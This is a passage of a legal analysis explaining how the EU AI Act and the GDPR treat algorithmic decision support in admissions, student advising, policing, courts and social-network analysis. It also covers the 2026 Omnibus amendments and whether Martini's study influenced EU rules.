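The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk. These duties depend on a system's purpose, and much less on whether a human makes the final decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers most of the study's cases.

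| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| University places | High-risk if the system determines admission or assigns people to institutions |
| Student advice | High-risk if the system evaluates learning outcomes, including to steer learning, or assesses what level of education a person can get |
| Police forecasts | Ban on predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits; other assessments of a person's risk of offending, or of becoming a victim, are high-risk; forecasts about places generally fall under neither |
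| Criminal courts | High-risk if the system helps judges to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case |
| Commercial analysis of social networks | No category of its own; high-risk if it serves to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance; the bans on harmful manipulation and social scoring also apply |

Under the police row, Chicago's old list would be high-risk where it scored people as possible victims and probably illegal where it scored them as possible offenders. The ban exempts software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. A daily score for everyone with a fingerprint record would be unlikely to qualify. COMPAS is harder to classify. A reoffending score based only on a personal profile comes close to being banned, while one that a judge uses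 alongside the facts of the case is more likely to be high-risk.

The high-risk list leaves large gaps in the row on social networks. A system that reads a customer's posts would be high-risk if a bank used it to decide on a loan, but not if a travel company used it to recommend a hotel. The list also omits accident and home insurance, which the study uses as examples. For such companies, the GDPR remains the main limit.

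The Act also covers only AI, defined as software that infers from its input how to produce an output. That definition excludes the rule-based systems that Martini and colleagues prefer for university places, and probably also an eAdvisor that flags everyone who has missed a compulsory course. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to such programs if no human takes part in the decision. German law used to exempt simple if-then decisions, such as a grade cut-off, but the GDPR dropped that exemption.

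A system on the high-risk list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exception could cover some of the court software that only sorts files, and the Act's recitals place tools that anonymise judgments, such as JANO, outside the high-risk category. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so it could not cover an eAdvisor that learns from data on former students and rates current ones.

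#### Oversight and explanation

Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The institution must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. A student whose adviser acts on an alert would therefore learn that software was involved.

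These duties resemble the conditions that Martini and colleagues set for judges, and they have the same weakness, because an adviser with 40 alerts may still approve them all.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. Unlike Article 22, it does not require the decision to be based solely on automated processing. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. National or EU law can restrict this right, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

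Article 86 would be the most useful provision for the student with a human adviser, but how useful depends on how much detail courts demand. A university could answer that the program had reported too few passed exams and that the adviser agreed after a review. That answer would describe the program's role without showing why it treated this student as a risk. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires more, namely an account of how the person's own data led to the result. Courts could read Article 86 the same way, but its wording does not require them to.

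### What applies in December 2026

The ban on predicting crime from profiles has been in force since February 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, entered into force six days before that date. It moved the date for the uses on the high-risk list to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The National Law Review lists education and law enforcement among the areas affected. Universities, police forces and courts therefore have another year before Articles 14 and 26 bind them or their suppliers. The new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 cover sexual images made without consent and child abuse material, so they do not affect the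 five uses.

The start date of Article 86 is less certain. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the AI Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Article 86 is not in the chapter on high-risk systems, but it only covers decisions based on such systems, and the rules that define them do not apply yet. A student who demanded an explanation now could cite the August date, but the university could reply that no listed system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

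The GDPR itself has not changed so far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. It also proposed letting companies rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even where a human could have taken the same decision. Neither change would have extended Article 22 to decision support.

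The member states first seemed to drop the idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council text that appeared to leave out the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), returns to describing Article 22 as a right, but its explanatory text appears to keep the easier exception for contracts. It adds that a company with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the least intrusive one.

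The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the Council and Parliament can negotiate only after that. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording, as do the two rulings.

Other parts of the Council's position could matter more for software that only advises. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council wants safeguards and a right to object for all processing of personal data by AI, whatever its legal ground, which would include an advising program with a human adviser. The Council would also make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for access to data, and people need to make a request for access to get the explanation from the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. In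 the Council of the EU's May draft, a request counts as excessive if, for example, its purpose is to harm court proceedings or burden a public authority. The university would have to demonstrate the abuse, so it should not be able to refuse a student who honestly wants to challenge a block, but a reluctant institution would have one more argument for delay.

### How far the study shaped these rules

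Martini had argued for broader rules before the study, in a 2019 report for the consumer federation vzbv, *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*. The report proposed controls on decision software, including wider duties to inform people, impact assessments and official supervision. He was also a member of the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government.

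The commission addressed advisory software directly in its October 2019 report, where it called a decision "algorithm-driven" if a person formally makes it but the software's output leaves them little real choice. The banks' decisions in the SCHUFA case fit this description well. The commission also recommended an EU regulation with five levels of risk, from no special rules for harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous. The European Commission mentioned this scheme in its February 2020 White Paper on AI, a precursor to the AI Act. This is a documented link between EU legislation and a body on which Martini sat, but the commission wrote its report collectively, so one cannot tell which ideas were his.

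EU law now resembles what "Automatisch erlaubt?" recommended, but the study cannot be shown to have influenced it. The study called on the EU to regulate decision support, which the AI Act does, and Article 14 of the Act resembles the study's conditions for judges. But the Data Ethics Commission had made its proposals three months before the study came out, and the EU's own expert group on AI had called for human oversight in April 2019. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't show whether the study had any influence either, since the Court of Justice does not normally cite academic work in its judgments.

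Germany's Data Ethics Commission also wanted rules for algorithmic systems in general, including those that follow fixed criteria, but the AI Act covers only AI. This matters for the study's cases because an adviser who blocks a student on the advice of a simple rule-based program owes no explanation under Article 86.
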